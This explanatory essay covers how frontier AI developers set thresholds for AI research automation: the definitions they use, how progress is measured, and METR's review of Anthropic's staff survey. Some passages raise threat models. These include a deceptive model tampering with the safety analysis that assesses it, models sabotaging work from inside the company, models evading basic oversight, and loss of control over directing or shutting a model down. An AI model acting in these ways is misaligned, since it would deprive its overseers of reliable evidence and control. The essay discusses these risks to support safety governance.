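# AI research automation thresholds: how far below full replacement of human researchers to set them

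## What AI research automation thresholds are and why they exist

An AI research automation threshold is a point, set in advance by an AI developer, at which the developer should have stronger precautions in place. It is reached when AI systems can do a stated share of the work of building better AI, or speed that work up by a stated amount. These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which companies such as Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out how they will handle severe risks from their own models. Companies have set the threshold at different levels. Some have put it at the level of a junior researcher and some at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, while others wait until AI can replace an entire research staff. The level chosen largely determines how much warning the threshold gives.

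### The work of building better models

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces more capable AI models. It starts with an idea, perhaps a cheaper way to train a model or a better set of practice problems for it. Someone writes code to test the idea in an experiment, usually on a small model first. This takes specialised computing hardware, or "compute". If the results are good, the idea goes into the next large training run, which takes far more compute, and researchers decide what to try next.

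AI already does part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of developers' frameworks by an independent evaluator of AI models, lists tasks to which language models contribute: generating training data, designing reward functions (the scoring rules that steer a model during training) and general programming. It is harder to say how much this help speeds up the whole process, because a gain at one stage may not carry through to the next. A researcher whose code arrives ten times faster may still wait just as long for the experiment to finish. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, centered on a hypothetical team for which everything other than coding takes half the time and strictly limits what the team can finish. Even instant coding could at most double that team's output.

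Developers therefore look at several stages at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's staff use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own), how researchers spend their time, and the code, experiments and measured model capability that result. Raw counts of activity are the least reliable of these measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, but warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

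### Why developers treat it as a hazard

A model that can do AI research poses an indirect risk, unlike a model with expertise in biological weapons, which is dangerous more directly. The most common concern, as METR describes it, is that AI capabilities will grow faster than people can provide oversight and safeguards. Before a new model goes into use, people have to test it for dangerous abilities, build protections and try to break them. Much of that work takes calendar time that does not shrink just because new models arrive more often. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automation could compress many years of progress into months. At anything like that rate, a developer could finish a new generation of models before it had finished testing the last one.

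Faster research could also bring other dangers sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend), as well as for automated research. Anthropic argues that AI R&D alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. Amazon gives a similar reason in its framework. The AI R&D threshold is unusual because the harm would mostly come from successors of the model that crosses it, some time later, so the threshold has to serve as a forecast of that harm.

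Another reason for these thresholds is the access such models would have. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, point out that Google DeepMind would probably build them into its own development and deployment processes, where a misaligned model could do damage without being told to. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then be producing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, and that a model capable of deception could tamper with this analysis, making the evidence of its safety least reliable when the company most needs it.

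In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a split among observers. Some expected AI research to become fully automated, with progress accelerating rapidly and humans understanding AI less well. Others saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The first view has gained ground among people working on AI. The signatories of a July 2026 statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

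### If-then commitments

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and the first developer adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk.

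Most frameworks center on a conditional promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will take certain precautions before going further. This form appeals because people who disagree about the future can still agree on the promise. A manager who doubts that AI will ever do a researcher's job gives up little by saying what the company would do if that happened.

OpenAI announced its current capability levels, "High" and "Critical", in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. AI self-improvement, OpenAI's label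 for automated AI R&D, is one of three categories the company tracks, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks.

The cybersecurity category provides an example of what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and began to monitor everything the model did, including its written reasoning. It also barred internal use of such models until they had passed an alignment evaluation, a test for unintended and harmful behaviour. Measures like these take time to build. The response time is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the precautions working.

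Frameworks differ in how firmly they commit developers to act once a threshold is crossed. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic loosened its commitments in February 2026, when it separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be right, but after this change, crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically halt development or deployment.

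Six of the twelve frameworks contain a threshold for AI R&D: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models. The definitions in use belong to three families:

- Replacement of a given kind of researcher: the threshold fires when AI can do the job of, for example, an entry-level member of the research staff.
- Pace: the threshold fires when AI progress reaches a stated speed, such as twice its earlier rate.
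- Full automation: the threshold fires when AI can do all the work of a developer's research staff at competitive cost.

A single framework can mix them. Anthropic's current threshold fires on either full automation or a doubling of pace.

### Threshold, margin and danger point

The danger point is the level of AI progress at which severe harm becomes possible unless precautions already work. The threshold sits below that point, and the distance between them is the margin. Nobody knows exactly where the danger point is, so a developer that sets a threshold is guessing at its location and choosing a margin, whether or not it does so explicitly.

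A well-placed threshold is crossed while the risk is still low, so crossing it does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

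Calendar months are a poor unit for the margin, because automation changes how much progress fits into a month. Four terms deal with this.

- Baseline month: the AI progress made in one month at the pace that held before AI contributed much to AI R&D. If an improvement would have taken half a year at that older pace, it is worth six baseline months, even if a developer now makes it in two.
- Pace multiple: the current speed of AI progress divided by the baseline speed. At a pace multiple of 2, a margin of twelve baseline months lasts six calendar months, and less if the pace goes on rising along the way.
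- Effective compute: training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, a common way of putting a number on progress. In Anthropic's example, three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold increase. If that is a normal year, then a year at double pace brings two years' growth, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. One baseline month on the same figures is a rise of about 20 percent.
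- Researcher uplift: the factor by which AI raises the effective output of research labour. A researcher who finishes in one week what used to take four has an uplift of 4. That was also the median estimate when Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees in March 2026, though The Decoder reported that the company itself thought the true figure somewhat lower.

Researcher uplift and the pace multiple are easy to confuse, but progress speeds up much less than researchers do, because experiments and training runs also need compute, and a faster researcher does not get more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a researcher uplift of roughly four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times once the faster pace has lasted for some months. A threshold set at "researchers twice as productive" would therefore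 be reached much sooner than one set at "progress twice as fast".

### Too late or too early

If the threshold is high, few people would dispute that crossing it calls for action. But by the time AI can replace a whole research staff, progress may already be several times faster than the baseline, and any remaining safety margin will pass quickly. If the precautions take six months to build and the margin lasts three, the threshold has failed to give enough warning, even though it was triggered as specified.

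A lower threshold gives a developer more time to prepare, but it can produce false alarms, where the danger never follows, or early alarms, where the danger is real but so far off that the developer bears the burden of precautions long before it needs them. After a few of either kind, people stop taking the alarm seriously, and a company that wrote its own threshold can also remove it. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a threshold at the level of an entry-level researcher. The version in force since July 2026 has no such threshold, though it says that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. Google DeepMind has moved the other way. Flynn and colleagues report that in April 2026 it added a lower tier of capability levels in some risk areas to notice less extreme risks sooner.

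### Where AI R&D stands in late 2026

This was mostly a question about the future until recently, when Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main result is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

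The speed-up was larger than Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected. According to Mowshowitz, he had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12x, three times the median in the March survey.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each judged that a threshold for AI research automation had been met, but they defined their thresholds differently. Anthropic's concerns the speed of AI progress, and the company declared on November 10 that it had met it. OpenAI defines its High level for AI self-improvement by comparison with the help of a human engineer. A week after Anthropic's declaration, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that the company had rated it High. In July, according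 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the company's new models had reached that level.

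## Thresholds defined by which human researchers AI can replace

The most familiar way to measure AI's ability to do research is to compare it with a human job. OpenAI's High level, which GPT-6.2 Astra reached in November 2026, does this, as do four other definitions that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have put into their frameworks since 2025. People can understand such a definition without a theory of AI progress, and those at an AI company have a fair idea of what a junior colleague does. A developer can also test a new model on the job's tasks before its researchers start using it, whereas a change in the pace of progress shows up only after they have used the model for some time. However, the definitions differ greatly in whom the AI has to match, how completely and at what price.

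### Five definitions, from lowest to highest

The table lists the definitions roughly in order of how much AI would have to do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses "ML R&D" (machine learning R&D) where other developers use "AI R&D".

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Cost limit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High (April 2025) | Have an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None | The same researchers in 2024 |
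| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 (March 2025, dropped in February 2026) | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | None | None |
| Google: ML R&D automation level 1 (April 2026 version) | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities" | "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | None |
| Anthropic: first test of the current threshold (July 2026 version) | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Within a factor of 5 | None |
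| OpenAI: Critical, leading indicator (April 2025) | Act as "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | None | None |

AI can reach OpenAI's High level without replacing anybody. The definition requires a model's combined effect on the research staff to equal that of giving each of them a good mid-career engineer. A model that fails at some of an engineer's tasks can still qualify by being much faster at the others. High is therefore probably a lower bar than AI R&D-4, even though a mid-career engineer is more senior than a new researcher. A company that could fully automate one junior researcher could, with enough compute, run one or even twenty copies for every member of its staff, which would probably be worth at least as much as one engineer each.

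High is also the only one of these definitions with a fixed baseline date. It compares OpenAI's researchers with what they could do in 2024. Without a fixed date, the company would compare each new model with researchers who already had the previous one. Five successive gains of 20 percent would then each look small, although together they multiply output by about 2.5.

OpenAI sees reaching High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. The only safeguard it lists specifically for High self-improvement is a set of security controls. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

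For AI R&D-4, Anthropic chose a smaller job but required AI to do all of it. "Remote-only" excludes work that a person has to be on site for, such as handling hardware. Anthropic set no limit on cost, so a model that could do the job at fifty times a junior's salary would have crossed the threshold, even if nobody would have used it at that price. The definition also didn't tie the job to a particular date, and a new researcher's job changes over time. When AI takes over the routine coding, the company gives its juniors other work, which will tend to be work that AI is still bad at. The threshold therefore gets harder to reach as models improve. Every definition that refers to a company's current staff has this problem.

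The level of automation Google's definition requires depends on what "any" means. If it means that AI could take over whichever team one picked, the level is close to full automation of Google's AI research. If a single team is enough, a model might qualify by automating one narrow specialty, such as making training code run faster, and the level is far lower. Google's recommended precautions suggest the first reading. Google calls for exceptional security at this level because anyone with such a model and enough compute could soon reach capabilities much more powerful than those elsewhere in the framework, and automating one specialty would hardly allow that.

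Google sets an alert threshold marginally below the level itself, to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. Google also introduced a lower tier in April 2026, but for this group of risks it measures how well a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight, not how much research the model can do.

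Anthropic's current test covers the entire research staff, so it includes deciding what to try next and dividing the work between teams. It is more lenient on cost than Google's test. Anthropic counts AI as competitive if it costs up to five times as much as the people, while Google requires roughly equal costs. If a team costs $4 million a year, AI that did the same work for $16 million would meet Anthropic's cost condition and fail Google's. This affects timing because the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall. If it fell tenfold each year, allowing five times the cost would mean the threshold was reached about eight months earlier.

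At the top of the scale, OpenAI's threshold requires a research agent that is better than human scientists, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much better or at which parts of the work. The company calls the agent a leading indicator of fully automated AI R&D and pairs it with a lagging indicator, a stated speed of progress. Either one is enough to meet the threshold. Because the definition of the agent has no cost limit, it could even be met before Anthropic's test if the first superhuman agents were extremely expensive to run.

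### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI's definition of High is about a whole research staff, but much of the published evidence comes from tests of single tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five of these. The most direct test uses 41 real bugs from research experiments at OpenAI, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 percent. In the other tests the model had to:

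- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor
- improve existing open-source models within five hours
- solve 72 problems from machine-learning competitions.

In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below High. The model scored meaningfully higher on debugging than the previous model but was still under the company's indicative threshold. OpenAI also cautioned that success with a small training setup does not show that a model can design and operate full-scale training runs.

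GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High eleven weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as calling it the first such model it is deploying externally, so there may have been earlier ones that it kept in-house. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, did not reach High.

A test on 41 bugs is much narrower than a claim about every researcher in a company, so OpenAI uses judgment to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. The company also weighs expert opinion and the quality of the tests, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Outsiders therefore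 cannot work out a model's rating from the definition and the scores alone.

The definition may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's November ratings still used the levels High and Critical.

### Why uneven skills are a problem

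The word "fully" is a weakness in three of the five definitions because AI skills are uneven. A junior researcher is at least passable at every part of the job, but a model may write and debug an experiment in minutes and then misread the result, or lose track of a project after a week. If every senior researcher in a company had such a model, they would run far more experiments, and the company's research might change radically. Yet the model could not do all of a junior researcher's job, so it would not meet AI R&D-4 or the two higher thresholds that also require full replacement.

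METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, gives a more extreme example. AI executes all the research, from engineering to analyzing results, while people still choose the overall direction. METR thinks this could still massively increase the rate of AI progress. But AI would not have fully replaced Anthropic's research staff, because people would still be doing part of the work. AI would not reach Google's automation level either if choosing the direction counts as part of a team's work.

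There are still reasons to set the threshold at full replacement. The tasks that AI cannot do may limit the pace of all the others, so that even a model that does 95 percent of a job makes little difference. People who remain involved can also notice when something is going wrong, and a company loses that protection when AI takes over the last of their work. Full replacement is therefore a real change, but it comes too late to serve as a good early warning.

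A replacement threshold can also be triggered too early. If a company's research is limited by compute rather than labour, it could automate every junior job with little change in its rate of progress.

One remedy is to stop requiring a model to match people at every task. OpenAI does this in its tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The middle tier describes a model whose impact is broadly equal to that of an expert doing complex, sustained work, but which "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses". For the top tier, a model has to outdo the best experts at most complex projects, but not all. High is similar, because a strength in one task can make up for a failure in another. These definitions are vague, because someone has to decide how much coding speed makes up for poor judgment about results, and two honest people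 could disagree widely about that.

### Anthropic's entry-level threshold, 2025 to 2026

The AI R&D-4 threshold lasted eleven months, long enough to see what happens when a developer tries to apply such a definition to models approaching it.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI R&D to its policy in October 2024, partly because it thought automated AI R&D might give early warning of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic required security strong enough to stop thieves without state backing. It also promised to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced those risks to an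 acceptable level.

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold required a document about misalignment once AI reached the skills of a new recruit. In a May 2025 note on its security standard, Anthropic explained that it saw the danger at this level as mainly sabotage by AI systems working inside the company, and generally not theft of the model. An AI system that can do everything a new employee does, with the same access, can also do much of the damage a disloyal employee could. AI R&D-4 therefore partly served to mark when Anthropic would need evidence that it could trust its own models.

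If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. At first, it tested models for an easier checkpoint, the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. If a model could not do that, the company considered both AI R&D thresholds ruled out.

By early 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, tests of this kind were no longer much help. Models scored so close to the maximum on most of the company's autonomy evaluations that the results couldn't rule anything out, so Anthropic turned to its own staff instead.

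### The Opus 4.6 staff survey

Sixteen employees took part. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Five participants at first chose an answer above the lowest, and Anthropic followed up with them by direct message. Anthropic reported that these five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the sixteen participants believed the model met the threshold.

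METR examined this evidence in spring 2026 and found it too weak to support the conclusion. One of the worst flaws was the answer scale, whose lowest option covered every probability under 50 percent. If all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that option, and the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring. A company that has to show its model is well short of a threshold needs a finer scale. METR suggested an option for "very unlikely", below 1 percent, or letting people enter any figure.

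The survey's framing may also have nudged people towards a low answer. Anthropic named the threshold in the title and told participants at the start that their answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so those who had underestimated the model weren't prompted to reconsider. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Still, employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form.

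One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The other fifteen participants put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after the follow-up.

A larger sample would have helped only to a limited extent. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity have made it sceptical of people's own estimates. Survey participants had to estimate something even harder to judge, namely what a model that some of them had barely used could do after three more months of work on its tools.

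METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low. Anthropic had privately given it further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but insufficient. METR relied largely on its own measurements of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field of research. Such a record of public use is good evidence, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to release a model, so an early warning cannot depend on it. For the future, METR recommended indicators that change earlier, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the various inputs to AI R&D. Anthropic expected "assessments like this to become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

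### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, shortly before METR began its review, Anthropic replaced its entire policy, and the new version no longer contained AI R&D-4. Anthropic still used the survey, however. In the February risk report, it had to show that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, a much higher level, and it argued mainly from the survey's finding about entry-level researchers. This inference is sound, because a model that cannot replace one junior researcher cannot replace a whole staff. But METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically before it had replaced everyone, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger.

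Anthropic's changelog calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and does not single out AI R&D-4. The reasons given in the policy concern the approach as a whole. One reason is that a single developer's restraint has limited value when others carry on. Another is that Anthropic does not think it can specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. Earlier versions attached lists of required controls to future levels of capability, which the company came to find too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument that the risks are under control, without specifying the argument's form. The trouble with the survey fits this reasoning, since it showed that a precisely worded threshold helps little when nobody has a good way to measure whether a model has reached it.

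The current policy keeps some of what AI R&D-4 required, but under a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage, which is close to the affirmative case AI R&D-4 required. The new threshold is arguably a better trigger for this argument, because a model could be able to sabotage work without being able to do a junior researcher's entire job.

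Nothing has replaced AI R&D-4 as a marker on the way to full automation. If AI transforms the company's research before full automation, the automated R&D threshold can be met only through its second test, a doubling of the pace of progress.

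## Thresholds defined by how fast AI progress becomes

A pace threshold is met when AI progress reaches a stated speed, regardless of which parts of the research AI has taken over. It can therefore apply to a model that transforms research without matching a junior colleague at everything. But to tell whether the pace of progress has doubled, a company needs a way to measure progress and a normal pace to compare it with. Anthropic has changed both its measure and its baseline since 2025.

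### Anthropic's first version

In March 2025 Anthropic called its pace threshold AI R&D-5. The threshold would fire if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying three factors:

- 4.2 for the growth in compute used to train leading models
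- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements added after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools.

Fitting two such years of growth into one would mean 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. At that point, Anthropic would require at least enough security to stop states from stealing the model. It also expected to write an affirmative case like the one for AI R&D-4.

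The 1,000-fold figure was useful because outsiders could at least try to estimate whether growth had passed it, but it was less certain than it looked. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and elsewhere in the same policy Anthropic admitted that it had no precise metric for improvements of this kind. Squaring the baseline also magnifies any error in it. If the true factor was 2, the threshold should have been about 550-fold.

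The test also didn't distinguish between causes of faster progress. Anthropic wanted AI R&D-5 to identify AI that accelerates AI progress, but a surge in spending on chips would also have counted towards the 1,000.

### The rewrites of February and April 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, reduced all this to one sentence. The threshold would be met once Anthropic determined that a model could bring about two years of progress, at about the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The speed-up now had to come from what a model could do, so buying more chips no longer counted. But Anthropic also dropped effective compute and the 1,000-fold figure, which left unclear what kind of progress it meant.

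After readers noticed the gap, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that the sentence could refer either to progress in aggregate AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the first. The second reading would have set a much lower threshold, because doubling researchers' output would much less than double the pace of progress.

Version 3.1 settled this point and made two other changes. It added the full replacement of Anthropic's research staff as an alternative way to meet the threshold. It also replaced the 2018–2024 average with a new baseline, the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". This baseline better isolates what AI adds, because progress can also speed up for other reasons, such as a company having far more chips than it had in 2021. But unlike the old average, which was a matter of historical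 record, the new baseline can't be observed, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would now be moving without its own models.

Anthropic presented the April update as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, although its changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to this threshold, surely including the change of baseline.

### What the July 2026 text requires

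The current wording dates from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It has several conditions, and Anthropic has to judge that all of them hold.

The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act on a forecast instead of waiting until progress has doubled. This is the most useful clause for early warning, but Anthropic does not specify how far ahead the forecast may reach or how confident the company must be in it. Under a literal reading, a company crosses the threshold whether it expects a doubling in three months or in three years.

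Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities to double, so a leap in mathematics alone would presumably not be enough. But Anthropic names no index that combines mathematics, coding and other capabilities. It also doesn't make clear whether it means its own progress or the whole industry's.

Anthropic defines a doubling as one year of progress equal to two years at the baseline rate. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

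Doubling the pace means squaring the 9 rather than doubling it, since growth of 18-fold in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace. If compute still only triples, researchers would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient in one year to reach 81. That would take three years at the normal rate, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

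The 81 in this example is not directly comparable to the 1,000 of 2025, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic lowered the threshold more than tenfold. The ninefold year is an illustration, and it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Without those improvements, the 2025 baseline would have been about 12-fold.

Progress then has to be twice as fast as two baselines. One, as in version 3.1, is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. The other, new in July, is the fastest extended rate it has observed without such contributions. Using the fastest rate makes the threshold harder to reach than using an average would. For example, if the fastest extended rate was 1.3 times the average, progress has to reach 2.6 times the average.

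A footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations. This applies to the earlier period that sets the record, so the new speed-up does not have to last that long. The footnote makes the threshold easier to reach, because one unusually large jump between two models cannot become the record that later progress must beat.

It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, rather than more staff, more compute or higher general productivity. The cause matters because when AI doubles a company's pace, the faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again, whereas doubling the pace by hiring does not make the next doubling any easier.

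"Plausible" is a low standard of proof, but probably a wise one, because working out exactly what caused a speed-up could take months, during which the pace may keep rising. However, in its summary of the same test, Anthropic refers to reasons that "likely" relate to automation, which is a stricter standard. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could rely on the stricter wording.

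Finally, the July wording requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could" do so. A doubling that AI caused but that looked set to level off would therefore not count. This seems too narrow, because even at a steady double pace, new generations of models would arrive twice as often and the company would have half as long to test each one.

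### Why a steady trend kept up by AI does not count

The July changes resolve a question that had come up in discussions of the policy, which was whether the company crosses the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown. Without AI, progress might have fallen to half its old speed, perhaps because compute is growing more slowly or good ideas are harder to find. If AI keeps progress at its old speed, progress is still twice as fast as it would be without AI.

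It could have under the April wording, because the only baseline was progress without AI. The table compares this wording with a test based only on past progress, like the one from March 2025, and with the two baselines of July 2026. The growth figures are invented yearly increases in effective compute, and the last three columns cover only the requirement that progress double in speed. For simplicity, the table assumes that the average and fastest past rates are the same.

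| Case | Growth without AI's help | Past growth | Actual growth | Past baseline only | No-AI baseline only | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 9× | 9× | 81× | Doubled | Doubled | Doubled |
| AI keeps up a slowing trend | 3× | 9× | 9× | Not doubled | Doubled | Not doubled |
| Compute grows much faster | 27× | 9× | 81× | Doubled | Not doubled | Not doubled |

A threshold that compares progress only with the past can be met by a boom in computing hardware, even without automation. One that compares progress only with a world without AI can be met by progress at its ordinary pace, if progress would have been slower without AI. Using both baselines avoids these errors, because progress must then be faster than it was in the past and faster than it would have been without AI.

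Anthropic argues that a steady trend is a reason to expect continued steady progress, as long as other factors keep slowing progress enough to offset the speed-up from AI. It wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and a steady trend is not a sign of that. The argument also fits the main reason for having such a threshold, because testers have as much time as before to test each model if new models arrive no more often.

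The offset may not last. In the table's second row, half of the progress already depends on AI, so if compute began to grow quickly again, the total pace could rise well above its old level without any further improvement in AI's research skills. Anthropic could still act in time if it foresaw the change, since it can rely on its expectations. But a company that looked only at the overall trend would have missed how much of its research AI was already doing.

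### OpenAI's fivefold test and Google DeepMind's acceleration level

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also includes a test of pace, which the company calls a lagging indicator. A model meets it by causing a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

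The test corresponds to a pace multiple of 5, which is far more demanding than a comparison with Anthropic's multiple of 2 may suggest. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one year would mean growth of 9⁵, or roughly 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for two years of progress in one.

OpenAI's baseline is simpler than Anthropic's. It is tied to a particular year, so it does not change as models improve, and nobody has to imagine research without AI. It also gives people two real models, o1 and o3, to compare. But OpenAI gives no way to tell whether two later models are as far apart as o1 and o3, and the later models may differ mainly in abilities that neither o1 nor o3 had.

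OpenAI explains the Critical level by describing acceleration to the point where its current oversight is no longer enough to identify and limit new risks. This nearly describes the danger point itself, so a test placed there leaves little margin unless the company has already used the earlier High level to prepare.

Google DeepMind has an acceleration level alongside its automation level. It covers models that have been used to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google does not define "substantially" with a number, so two assessors could agree that progress had become 1.7 times as fast and still disagree about whether Google had reached the level. The definition is also based on what a model has already done and does not mention forecasts. This delay matters less if precautions begin before the level is reached, and Google DeepMind (2025)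 states that it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches the critical levels in its framework.

### Does a fivefold test fire too late?

The online essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's pace test would be triggered only after about three years' worth of progress. The calculation takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps overnight to five times its normal pace and stays there. Six months at that pace equal 30 months of normal progress, or two and a half years. The essay rounds this up to about three, which doesn't undermine its argument. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would produce six generations of models in those six months, each as big a step as the one from o1 to o3.

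The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If "several months" means three, the total falls to 15 baseline months.
- If the pace goes on climbing steadily from 5 to 10 during the six months, the total is 45.
- If the pace first takes a year to climb steadily from 1 to 5, that year adds another 36, for a total of 66.

The overnight jump is the essay's least realistic assumption, and it favours OpenAI. If the pace rose gradually, a lot of progress would happen before the company started counting the months. But 6 of the 30 baseline months would have passed at the normal pace anyway.

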